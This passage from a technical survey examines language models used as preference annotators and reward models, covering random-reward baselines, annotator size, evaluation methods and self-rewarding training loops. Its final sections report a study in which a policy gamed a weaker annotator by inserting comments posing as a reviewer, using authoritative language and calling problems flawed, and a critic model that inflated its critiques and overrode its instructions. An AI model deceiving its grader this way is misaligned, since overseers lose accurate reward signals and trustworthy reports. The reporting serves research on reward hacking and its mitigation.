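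Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in the model's training data, and says an unsuitable prompt format probably made the model's initial accuracy look too low. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that the training activates memorized answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data it describes as free of such overlap, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random-reward training can make an existing ability easier to use if the prompt already brings out some of it.

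The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained on meaningless rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards not based on the correct answer changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the model.

These experiments used reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. With DPO, Gao and colleagues found that random labels made the policy slightly worse, so there is less reason to expect large gains from meaningless preference labels. But a preference pipeline can also improve a policy in ways that don't depend on the annotator's judgment. Many first fine-tune the policy on good responses, and some use a second model to choose the final version, as Lee and colleagues did.

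A developer can find out what the labels contributed by repeating the run with random labels, where the preferred response in each pair is chosen by chance. The starting model, the pairs, the number of steps and the method of choosing the final version should stay the same. If the policy gains 6 points with the annotator's labels and 5 with random ones, the annotator's labels account for about 1 point. Both runs need several random seeds, because a difference that small could easily be chance. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing results with random rewards, testing more than one family of models, and using benchmarks that are newer than the model.

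Comparing the annotator with a coin-flip run can't distinguish good judgment from a useful bias, so developers should also consider a run that always labels the longer response as better. If that policy does as well as the annotator's, the annotator may have contributed little beyond a preference for length. If people have already labeled the pairs, a third run can test whether the annotator's errors are worse than random ones. Following Tao and Li, the developer reverses human labels at random until the share reversed matches the annotator's flip rate, then trains on the result. If the annotator's labels produce a worse policy than the randomly reversed labels do, its errors probably have a harmful pattern, and more labels from the same annotator won't fix it.

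## How capable an annotator must be, and how to test one

No single level of capability makes an annotator usable, because producing readable output, agreeing with reference labels more often than chance and providing a useful training signal require different levels of capability. Models with about 1 billion parameters can produce readable verdicts if the format is simple. Some models not much larger can check a solution against an answer key, while others several times their size score conversations little better than chance. How large an annotator must be before its labels help a policy depends partly on what the developer measures in the policy. Size is also a poor way to compare annotators from different years, since some 4-billion-parameter models from 2026 judge better than 27-billion-parameter models from 2025.

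### An early curve of agreement against size

Bai and colleagues measured how well models of different sizes could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless of two responses. Anthropic researchers had earlier written 221 such comparisons, but models were by then getting well over 90% of them right, so Bai and colleagues added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Some of these paired an evasive response with a better one that was both harmless and helpful.

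Researchers gave the comparisons to pretrained models as multiple-choice questions. Larger models agreed more often with the researchers' own rankings. Writing out reasoning before answering significantly increased agreement for the larger models, and averaging over five samples of reasoning increased it a little more. The benchmark was a set of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. From the trend, the researchers projected that prompted models with more than 52 billion parameters, the largest size they used, would be competitive with those preference models.

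The projection has held up at least for ordinary chat. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared annotators' choices with 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. A prompted GPT-4o agreed with the votes 67.7% of the time, and the best of the trained scorers agreed 66.6% of the time.

Larger annotators agreed more with the researchers. The curve can't show how much of that rise came from better judgment rather than a better grasp of the question format, because most of the annotators were base models.

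### Sixteen small annotators

*SLMJury*, published in June 2026, tested 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as annotators. Qwen2.5 32B and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B (also one of the 16 annotators) first each attempted 32,412 problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each annotator then received a problem, the reference answer and a solution, and judged whether the solution was correct, which gave 64,824 verdicts per set-up. The annotator had ten tokens for a one-word verdict in the short version, while in the long version it could reason first and had up to 8,192 tokens.

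The annotators also scored 1,600 news summaries and 80 conversations from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the summary scores with those of human experts and the conversation scores with those of two much larger models. The last two columns show the rank correlations.

| Annotator | Correctness, short | Correctness, long | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
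| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 73.9% | 79.9% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 88.2% | 87.6% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
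| Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) | – | 88.2% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Every model gave a readable verdict on correctness at least 94% of the time, and most did so more than 99% of the time, so readability was not the obstacle. But the task needed only one word, and the parser accepted "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. *PRIMEAPE* asked for five verdicts at once, in seven languages, and accepted only explicit ones. Three of the same models, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave only 63% to 74% of the verdicts there in readable form. Asking for an explanation before each verdict raised this share by 11 points on average.

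The accuracy figures overstate how well the models judged solutions, because most of the solutions were correct. The two solvers' success rates imply that an annotator that always answered "correct" would have scored about 68%. LLaMA 3.2 1B scored lower than this in both versions, and Qwen3 0.6B only matched it without reasoning. The other 14 models beat it, so the threshold for this task was around 1 billion parameters.

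Even a model well above that size can fail on part of the data. About 85% of the solutions to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, were correct. Qwen2.5 7B judged only 61% of all the solutions accurately in the short version, so it must have rejected many correct ones. With reasoning, its accuracy reached 86%, about what it would have scored by always answering "correct".

Of the 13 models that could do both versions, eight were more accurate on general reasoning when they wrote out their thinking, but eight were more accurate on mathematics when they gave a one-word verdict. With written reasoning, Qwen3 4B rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, while Qwen2.5 3B fell from 91% to 80% on competition mathematics. The researchers found that long reasoning sometimes led the annotator to follow a plausible solution to its wrong conclusion, even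 though it had been shown the right answer.

Phi-4 was the best annotator for correctness but only ninth for conversations. It also came first for summaries, so it could judge more than right and wrong. Phi-4-Reasoning, which has the same base model and further training in reasoning, came first for conversations. The exact ranks are uncertain because the test used only 80 conversations and took larger models' scores as the reference, but the gap between the two models' conversation scores, 0.22 and 0.57, is large. Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, also did well on correctness (88%) but poorly on conversations (0.07).

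Preference labeling is harder than the correctness task because it usually has no reference answer. The researchers left labeling without a reference answer to later work. Their reference verdicts may also contain errors. On HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, six of the strongest annotators scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with long reasoning. The researchers attribute the low scores to the task's need for common sense, but the annotators only had to compare an answer with the key. Such similar scores suggest that the program that extracted the solvers' answers may have extracted some of them incorrectly.

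Combining annotators hardly helped. The best panel of three reached 89.6% by majority vote, almost the same as Phi-4 alone. In *PRIMEAPE*, a vote among the five best annotators did slightly worse than the best one. Voting corrects only errors that the annotators don't share, and these five shared many. When one was wrong, any other was wrong on 69% of the same comparisons, compared with 38% overall.

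### Annotator size inside a training pipeline

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, varied the annotator's size in a full pipeline at OpenAI. The policy had to refuse harmful requests briefly and politely, and answer harmless ones. The annotator judged each response against short statements, such as "contains a short apology", and the program read the probability of "yes". The reward was

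total reward = s + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here s is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, φᵢ is the probability the annotator assigns to statement i being true (or a combination of such probabilities), and wᵢ is a weight. The researchers generated four responses of known quality to each prompt and fitted the weights so that a better response would score at least one point higher than a worse one.

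The annotators came in four sizes, the largest comparable to that of GPT-4. The last two columns show how often a flawed response received a higher reward than the ideal one.

| Annotator | Compute, relative to the largest | Accuracy on statements | Ranking errors, harmful requests | Ranking errors, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
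| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

On 14 of the 21 statements, the accuracies of the two smallest annotators add up to almost exactly 100%. For instance, the extra-small annotator was right 5.6% of the time about whether a response expresses an inability to comply, and the small one was right 94.4% of the time. The simplest explanation is that one gave nearly the same answer every time and the other nearly always gave the opposite. If so, much of the small annotator's 68.1% accuracy reflects how common each answer was in the test.

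Even the extra-small annotator's rewards usually ranked the ideal refusal first. An annotator that always leans toward "yes" may still give "yes" a slightly higher probability when the statement is true, and the fitted weights can use that difference. The weights can also turn negative if the annotator gives "yes" a higher probability when the statement is false. Data with a known ranking therefore made up for much of the annotator's weakness, as human labels did for the probes of annotators' activations.

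Mu and colleagues then trained policies with each annotator. The policies were about equally safe whatever the annotator's size, but those trained with larger annotators refused fewer harmless requests. Refusal style was good with the smallest annotator, worse with the middle ones and good again with the largest. The researchers suggest that small annotators mainly encouraged refusal, so the policy learned to refuse well. A developer who measured only unsafe answers would have judged the smallest annotator as good as the largest.

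### Does agreement predict a better policy?

Frick and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of whether agreement predicts policy quality. They used nine trained scorers to label responses to the same 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on each set of labels. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting policies in 12,190 blind votes.

Five of the nine policies were rated above the starting model. The other four were rated level with it or slightly below, including those trained with the largest scorer (340 billion parameters) and with a 20-billion-parameter scorer. The 7-billion-parameter version of the latter produced a clearly better policy than the 20-billion-parameter version. All nine scorers were popular and did well on RewardBench, the main benchmark of the time, so a scorer could be large and do well on the benchmark without providing a useful signal.

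The best predictor of a policy's rating was how often the scorer agreed with human votes on individual pairs, with a correlation of about 0.77. How well a scorer ranked whole models had almost no relation to the policy's rating. A scorer's results on its weakest kinds of prompt tended to predict the rating better than its average did, perhaps because training exploits whatever a scorer judges badly. The correlation comes from only nine policies, so by the usual formula the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The experiment also used trained scorers, not prompted annotators. Still, among the measures that are easy to run, pair-by-pair agreement on human-labeled data has the most evidence behind it.

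### Small open-weight annotators in late 2026

When JudgeBench, the test of objectively correct answers, appeared in 2024, even GPT-4o was close to guessing on its pairs. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports these scores for open-weight models:

| Annotator | JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 56.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 81.2% |
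| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 90.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 154 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 8 points for scores near 50%. With that margin, neither of the two smallest models was distinguishable from chance. Models in this family became able to judge such pairs somewhere between 2 and 4 billion parameters, while the older Mistral and Gemma models did much worse with six times as many.

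*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of abilities, including factual accuracy, safety and following precise instructions. It uses new prompts collected from people, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Except in the ties category, each case has one right response and three wrong ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so guessing scores 25%.

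The developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, used both benchmarks to choose an annotator for training. They wanted to replace Qwen3 235B, which needed four servers, with a newer model that fitted on one. They chose Qwen3.6 27B because it scored 84.0% on JudgeBench and 76.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with 77.5% and 76.1% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3.5 35B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, also beat Qwen3 235B on JudgeBench but scored only 65.5% on RewardBench 2. It scored 44% on ties, where several answers are equally good, compared with 76% for Qwen3 235B.

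All three scored only 41–46% at recognizing which response followed precise instructions. They might have scored higher if the prompt had asked about the instructions instead of helpfulness. Still, this category is the closest to the Moon example, where the criteria are exact and the more attractive response is wrong.

Trained scorers remain strong for their size. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter scorer Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 87.6% on RewardBench 2 and 76.4% on JudgeBench, while a prompted Qwen3 32B reached 73.2% and 61.5%. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because prompts, reasoning settings and the choice of pairs differ.

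### Instruction following or general capability?

None of these results shows how much of an annotator's success comes from following the annotation prompt. A model that can solve a JudgeBench problem can pick the right response while ignoring most of its instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests whether an annotator can judge how well other models followed instructions, not how well the annotator follows its own. No study appears to isolate an annotator's instruction following from its general capability and then relate it to label agreement. Such a study might compare versions of one model that have the same knowledge but different instruction-following training.

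Format compliance is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In *SLMJury*, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B both gave readable one-word verdicts essentially every time, but the 7B model was 77.5% accurate and the 14B model 89.5%.

The closest evidence comes from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It had Qwen3 models check responses against written criteria and obtained their verdicts in three ways: from the models' written answers, their token probabilities, and a trained probe. The figures are accuracies weighted by each criterion's importance.

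| Annotator | Written verdict | Token probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 37.0% | 58.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.8% | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.0% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 90.7% | 91.4% |

From the smallest model to the largest, written verdicts improved by 52 points and the probe by only 11. Much of the improvement in larger models on this task therefore seems to come from a better ability to turn information they already have into a verdict. As with the earlier probes, however, part of the probe's advantage may come from the labeled examples used to train it. A developer who must use a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters is better off avoiding written verdicts.

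### Testing an annotator

Because results transfer so poorly between tasks, a developer has to test the annotator on the task it will perform. The test needs a few hundred human-labeled pairs that use the pipeline's own prompts and responses from its own policy. A stronger model's labels cannot safely replace the human ones. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best annotator models agreed with one another (0.46) more than with people (0.28), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

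Having two people independently label some of the pairs helps, because their agreement rate shows what a good score would be. The best prompted annotators of 2024 matched only about two-thirds of Chatbot Arena votes, so 65% would have been a respectable score there, though a poor one on pairs where people almost always agree.

The test should use the same prompt, parser and settings as the pipeline. *PRIMEAPE* tried three wordings of its prompt on 35 combinations of language and criterion, and the same annotator came first under all three wordings in only four combinations. If the developer tries several prompts, the final score should come from pairs that weren't used to choose among them. With five equally good prompts tested on 300 pairs, the top score could be about three points too high by chance.

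The annotator judges each pair in both orders. The main result is its agreement averaged over the two orders, reported with the share of verdicts that change when the order is reversed. The two verdicts on a pair count as one observation, so 300 pairs give 300 observations, not 600.

**Simple baselines.** Always choosing the first response scores exactly 50% when averaged over both orders. Always choosing the longer response may score well above or below that. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, a length rule was right on only 42% of pairs from RewardBench 2, but Mukherjee and Sitaram found that length alone could predict 96% of the labels in their version of that benchmark. The two studies presumably formed their pairs differently, so the developer should compute the length baseline on the same pairs used to test the annotator.

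If the annotator can call ties, or labels single responses as good or bad, its accuracy should also be compared with that of always giving the most common label. This baseline scored 66% in *PRIMEAPE*, where people called 95% of the safety comparisons ties, and only one of the 12 annotators beat it. Calculating accuracy separately for each label and then averaging the results removes the advantage of always giving the same answer.

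**Uncertainty.** If an annotator agrees with people on a share p of n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 65% agreement on 300 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 300), or 5.4 points. The true figure is probably between 60% and 70%, which is clearly better than chance. But by the earlier formula for random errors, an annotator with 60% agreement must label about four times as many pairs as one with 70%. Testing the annotator on about 970 pairs would narrow the margin to 3 points.

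It is harder to show that an annotator beats a baseline than that it beats chance. Suppose the annotator is right on 195 of the 300 pairs (65%) and a rule that always picks the longer response is right on 180 (60%). Only the pairs where exactly one of them is right help show which is better. If the annotator alone is right on 55 pairs and the length rule alone on 40, the annotator leads by 15 pairs, but the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √95, or 19 pairs. The annotator may therefore be no better than the length rule. The same calculation works for comparing two annotators.

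The developer should also break the results down by kind of prompt, because results on the weakest kinds predicted policy quality better than the average did. If 300 pairs are split into six groups of 50, each group's result has a margin of error of about 13 points, so only large weaknesses will show.

**Reversing the criterion.** Agreement alone can't show whether the annotator used the stated criterion. To find out, the developer can run the same pairs again with the criterion turned around, for example by asking for the response with *more* factual errors instead of fewer. An annotator that follows the prompt should now choose the other response. There are four possible results for each pair:

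| Asked for fewer errors | Asked for more errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the more accurate response | Chooses the less accurate one | It follows the criterion |
| Chooses the more accurate response | Chooses the more accurate one | It picks what it likes, whatever the prompt asks for |
| Chooses the less accurate response | Chooses the less accurate one | It favors something else, such as polish, or reacts to the word "errors" |
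| Chooses the less accurate response | Chooses the more accurate one | It understands the criterion backwards |

An annotator in the second row can have high label agreement and still be useless for a criterion that differs from its habits. Each pair needs to be shown in both orders here too, because otherwise an annotator that always picks the first slot would seem to choose the same response twice. Random guessing produces all four results equally often, so a single pair is weak evidence and the developer should look at the totals.

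The two wordings should be equally simple. If one is "fewer errors" and the other is "not the one with fewer errors", the annotator may fail because it handles negation poorly. Some annotators may also refuse to pick the more harmful of two responses, so errors or length is a better criterion for this check than harm. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) audits seven annotators, from Gemma 4 31B to GPT-5.4, for a related bias tied to the direction of the scoring scale.

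An annotator whose verdicts stay the same when its instructions change may be judging well or failing to follow the instructions. In *SLMJury*, adding an instruction to be lenient and give partial credit lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10 points and hardly affected Qwen3 14B. Qwen3's steadiness was right in that test, because the main prompt still defined a correct solution as one that matched the reference. If the criterion itself changed, the same steadiness would be a criterion failure.

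Most of the test's cost is for human labels, which would come to about $200 for 300 pairs at 67 cents each. Testing the annotator on those pairs in both orders, with two versions of the criterion, takes 1,200 calls. These would cost about $3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro at the prices and lengths assumed earlier.

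## What a weak annotator rules out for a pipeline

An annotator can do well on a test set and still barely improve a policy, because its labels help only if they contain information the policy hasn't already learned from its other training data. A model that labels its own responses must be able to judge them, and an annotator that stays the same while the policy improves may become easy to exploit.

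### When imitation works as well as feedback

In 2023, many open pipelines first trained a policy to imitate responses from GPT-3.5, then improved it with preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the labels mainly made up for the weaker GPT-3.5 responses. They compared this pipeline with a simpler one that imitated GPT-4 directly.

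Both pipelines used the same instructions. In the pipeline with feedback, the researchers first fine-tuned a base model to imitate GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the instructions. For each remaining instruction, GPT-4 compared a GPT-3.5 response with one from the fine-tuned model, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on GPT-4's preferences. In the simpler pipeline, they fine-tuned the base model to imitate GPT-4's responses to all the instructions. They repeated the experiment with Claude in place of GPT-4.

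The policies were tested on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares a policy's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. The annotator was also the grader, with the same prompt in both roles, which should have favored the policies trained on its labels.

Adding feedback to a model trained to imitate GPT-3.5 could raise its win rate by more than 10 percentage points, although Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But for every base model, imitating the annotator's responses alone matched or beat the pipeline with feedback. Feedback added little or nothing when the same model supplied both the responses to imitate and the labels.

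The researchers offer a possible explanation using a simulation with 100 possible responses, ranked by quality. A strong teacher's responses typically rank around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's responses produced better results on average than training on 500,000 labeled pairs of the student's own, even though the labels came from the true quality scores. Accurate labels could not compensate for the lack of very good responses to reinforce in the student's pairs.

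Better responses in the pairs are not always enough, however. The win rate depended far more on which model was trained than on which model wrote the responses. Llama 7B reached 45.0% after training on pairs that included its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral 7B's, while Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama 7B's.

Sharma and colleagues conclude only that replacing people with models in a pipeline designed for human feedback may be inefficient. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. A language model can write a good answer with little compute, and comparing two answers may take more because the model has to read both. The researchers still expect feedback to work when the pairs include good enough responses and the labels are accurate.

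### When the annotator is no stronger than the policy

The advice to imitate the annotator doesn't apply if the annotator's responses are no better than the policy's. Its labels may still help if the annotator can recognize a good response more reliably than the policy can write one. For example, labels from PaLM 2 XS improved a policy of the same size.

That result is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' findings. The PaLM 2 policy had first learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and the annotator may have been able to recognize summaries better than those. A weak annotator therefore doesn't rule out improvement, but its labels are unlikely to give the policy knowledge that neither model has. The labels will probably also help less when the policy has already learned from very good responses.

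Imitation can also make a policy worse. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on top-rated responses from 2023 models. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 33.7% after three passes through the data but fell to 24.0% after ten, probably because many of the responses were worse than the policy's own. *Olmo 3* likewise found that further imitation hurt its model while preference pairs helped it. Preference feedback is therefore most attractive when the policy is already as good as the responses it could imitate.

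In their main experiment, run in 2024, Tsai and colleagues tested whether the annotator had to be a closed model. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote five responses to each prompt. The annotator scored these and a stronger model's response on a scale from 0 to 6, and DPO trained the policy on pairs whose scores differed enough. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4o.

| Policy | Before training | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from a larger open-weight model |
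|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 45.3% | 40.1% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 18.4% | 16.3% (Mistral Large 2) |

The open-weight annotators kept 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. The true difference between annotators may be smaller, because GPT-4o was also the grader and graders tend to favor policies trained on their own data. Each result comes from a single run.

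Some of the gain came from the stronger model's responses. In separate runs with GPT-4o, leaving those responses out lowered the final win rate by at least 6 points. The researchers did not record which model wrote the stronger responses in the runs with open-weight annotators, so those runs show only that an open-weight model can do the scoring. They also provide little evidence about weak annotators, since both open-weight models were many times larger than the policies they trained. Even so, Mistral Large 2 followed the output format less consistently than the other two annotators, and the policy it trained did no better after three rounds than after one.

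### Teaching a model to judge its own responses

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues use the same model as annotator and policy. They hoped that training would improve both its responses and its judgment, so that each round would start with better labels than the last.

The researchers began with the base version of Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate a response. For the evaluation examples, they had human rankings of responses but no written evaluations, so they fine-tuned a version of the model on the responses alone and prompted it to write a short justification and a score out of five. They kept an evaluation only if the scores ranked the responses as people had. Many of the scores were 4, so they discarded some of those examples to make the set less lopsided.

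In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored every response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. DPO then trained the model on these pairs, using 3,964 in the second round and 6,942 in the third.

| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on responses only | 65.1% | – |
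| Round 1, evaluation examples added | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| Round 2 | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| Round 3 | 81.7% | 20.4% |

Most of the improvement in judgment came from the evaluation examples. The two later rounds added 3 points, which could be due to chance on a test set of 541 examples.

Without the evaluation examples, the loop ran short of data. The model did not always give a score in the required format, and when it did, the score was usually 4. Two responses with the same score can't form a preference pair, so the researchers obtained only 541 pairs for the second round and 429 for the third. The model still improved, but it fell far behind the version that had learned to evaluate.

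The wording of the annotation prompt mattered even more than the evaluation examples. An earlier prompt described five levels of quality and asked the model to choose one. The final prompt told it to add a point for each of five criteria the response met. Before the model had seen any evaluation examples, its agreement with human rankings was 26.6% with the earlier prompt and 65.1% with the final one. Tied scores may explain part of the low figure, but the rank correlation with people was also negative with the earlier prompt, at −0.18, compared with 0.25 with the final one. Yuan and colleagues think the model had trouble breaking the multiple-choice question into smaller judgments, which the final prompt did for it. Anyone who tried only the earlier prompt might have concluded that the model couldn't judge responses at all.

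The rising win rates should be read with some caution because average response length more than doubled between the first round and the third. The researchers also compared responses to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each response, and found the same order of improvement.

On AlpacaEval, win rates rose for most kinds of instruction but not for mathematics and logical reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 60.3% after the first round to 57.7% after the third. The researchers suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they note that their prompts included little mathematics. The model may also have been unable to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, in which case training on its labels could not favor correct ones. This would fit the later experiment, in which models improved at mathematics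 using their own labels, but only after learning from o1's judgments how to compare steps.

### How much can a base model teach itself?

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar loop with the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It examines how few human labels a base model needs to become a useful annotator, and reports the model's accuracy on RewardBench at each stage.

| Annotator | RewardBench |
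|---|---|
| Base model, prompted with three examples | 49.2% |
| Fine-tuned on 4,000 human scores | 66.9% |
| The same, with averaged scores | 84.6% |
| Also trained on its own scores for 20,000 responses | 86.3% |

Changing how the researchers read the scores gained nearly 18 points, as much as fine-tuning on human scores did. The annotator originally gave each response a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers replaced this with an average of all eleven possible scores, weighted by the probability the annotator gave each one. If it gives 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40%, the score is 8.4. Two responses that would both have received an 8 can now have different scores, so the annotator can rank them.

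For Llama 3.1 70B, He and colleagues found that averaging scores this way made the trained policy slightly worse. Yasunaga and colleagues used the scores differently. They needed to find the best of 200 responses to each prompt, and whole-number scores would have left many of those tied. Their final annotator was right on only 53.7% of RewardBench's harder chat pairs, which is little better than guessing.

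To train the policy, the researchers first had the base model imitate 5,000 example responses. In each of ten further rounds, the annotator picked the best responses to 50,000 new prompts, and the base model learned to imitate everything collected so far. GPT-4o gave the final policy an average score of 8.22 out of ten, compared with 8.25 for Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose training used millions of human annotations.

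Most of that improvement came from imitating the 5,000 responses, which raised the score to 7.94 from the 4.00 that the base model got when prompted with three examples. Ten rounds of feedback from the annotator added the remaining 0.28 points. They also required a lot of computation, as the whole procedure took about five days on 512 high-end GPUs. A base model can therefore become a fairly good annotator for ordinary chat with a few thousand human labels, but good example responses are at least as important.

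### When a model's own reward signals disagree

A model trained with DPO can score a response when prompted, or a program can compute the response's implicit reward, which depends on how much training raised its probability. If the model had learned its own preferences well, both methods should usually pick the same response.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) checked this with Mistral 7B, which had first been taught to judge with 2,000 evaluation examples. Over three rounds of training the model on its own labels, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

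The written scores were probably the main problem. On RewardBench, excluding ties, they were right only about 50% of the time for Mistral 7B and 60% for its instruction-tuned version. A signal no better than chance disagrees with any other signal about half the time, however good the other one is. The implicit reward was more accurate, and training on its labels raised the length-corrected win rate from 10.7% to 14.2%, while training on the written scores left it unchanged.

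When the instruction-tuned version trained on its written scores, its win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its responses became almost twice as long. Corrected for length, the win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model may thus appear to improve itself when it is mostly learning to write longer responses. Llama 2 70B had gained about 10 points with the same method, but Yuan and colleagues did not correct that figure for length.

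Zhou and colleagues propose training the two signals to agree. When one signal's confidence about a pair is at least 70%, a penalty pulls the other toward it, and DPO uses only pairs where the two already agree. The researchers also averaged the prompted verdicts over two prompts and both response orders, and penalized long responses. After three rounds, Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate was 24.9%, compared with 15.9% when an existing trained scorer supplied the labels.

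No single change explains this result. In the last round, leaving out the penalty for disagreement lowered the win rate by 2.2 points, and using all pairs instead of only those on which the two signals agreed lowered it by 2.5. Either way, the win rate still rose by about 4 points in that round. The signals can also agree and both be wrong, because they come from the same model and can share a bias. A developer still needs human labels to find these shared errors.

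### A policy that learns to fool its annotator

Even an annotator that starts out about as capable as the policy can fall behind during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using hard competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the annotator was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The annotator could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

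The annotator judged each solution's final answer eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts that called it correct. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the policy's accuracy, which rose at first and then fell, even as the reward kept rising.

The policy had learned to influence the annotator. It added comments to its solutions written as if by the annotator or a reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the annotator's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These were criterion failures, because the prompt's only criterion was whether the final answer was correct.

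After the switch to preference comparisons, in which the annotator chose between two solutions, the policy learned to exploit the annotator even faster because the annotator's choices depended on things other than correctness. Asking the policy to write its solution in numbered steps did not help either.

### How far debate helps

A form of debate did help. A copy of the policy reads each solution and writes a short critique, which the annotator reads before giving its verdicts. If six of the eight verdicts favor the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The critic therefore receives more reward by pointing out errors the annotator would have missed. Both roles use the same model, so the critic improves along with the policy.

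| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Annotator alone | 72.6% |
| Annotator with debate | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the annotator and the answer checker. The gain of 2 points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. That stability is more useful than the gain, because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

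Debate adds a second model, the critic, that can earn reward by fooling the annotator. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though the limit also prevented the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. They think the critic will normally learn to exploit the annotator unless developers restrict it. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws, but by late in training the reward had overridden this instruction, and the critic rarely conceded that a solution was right.

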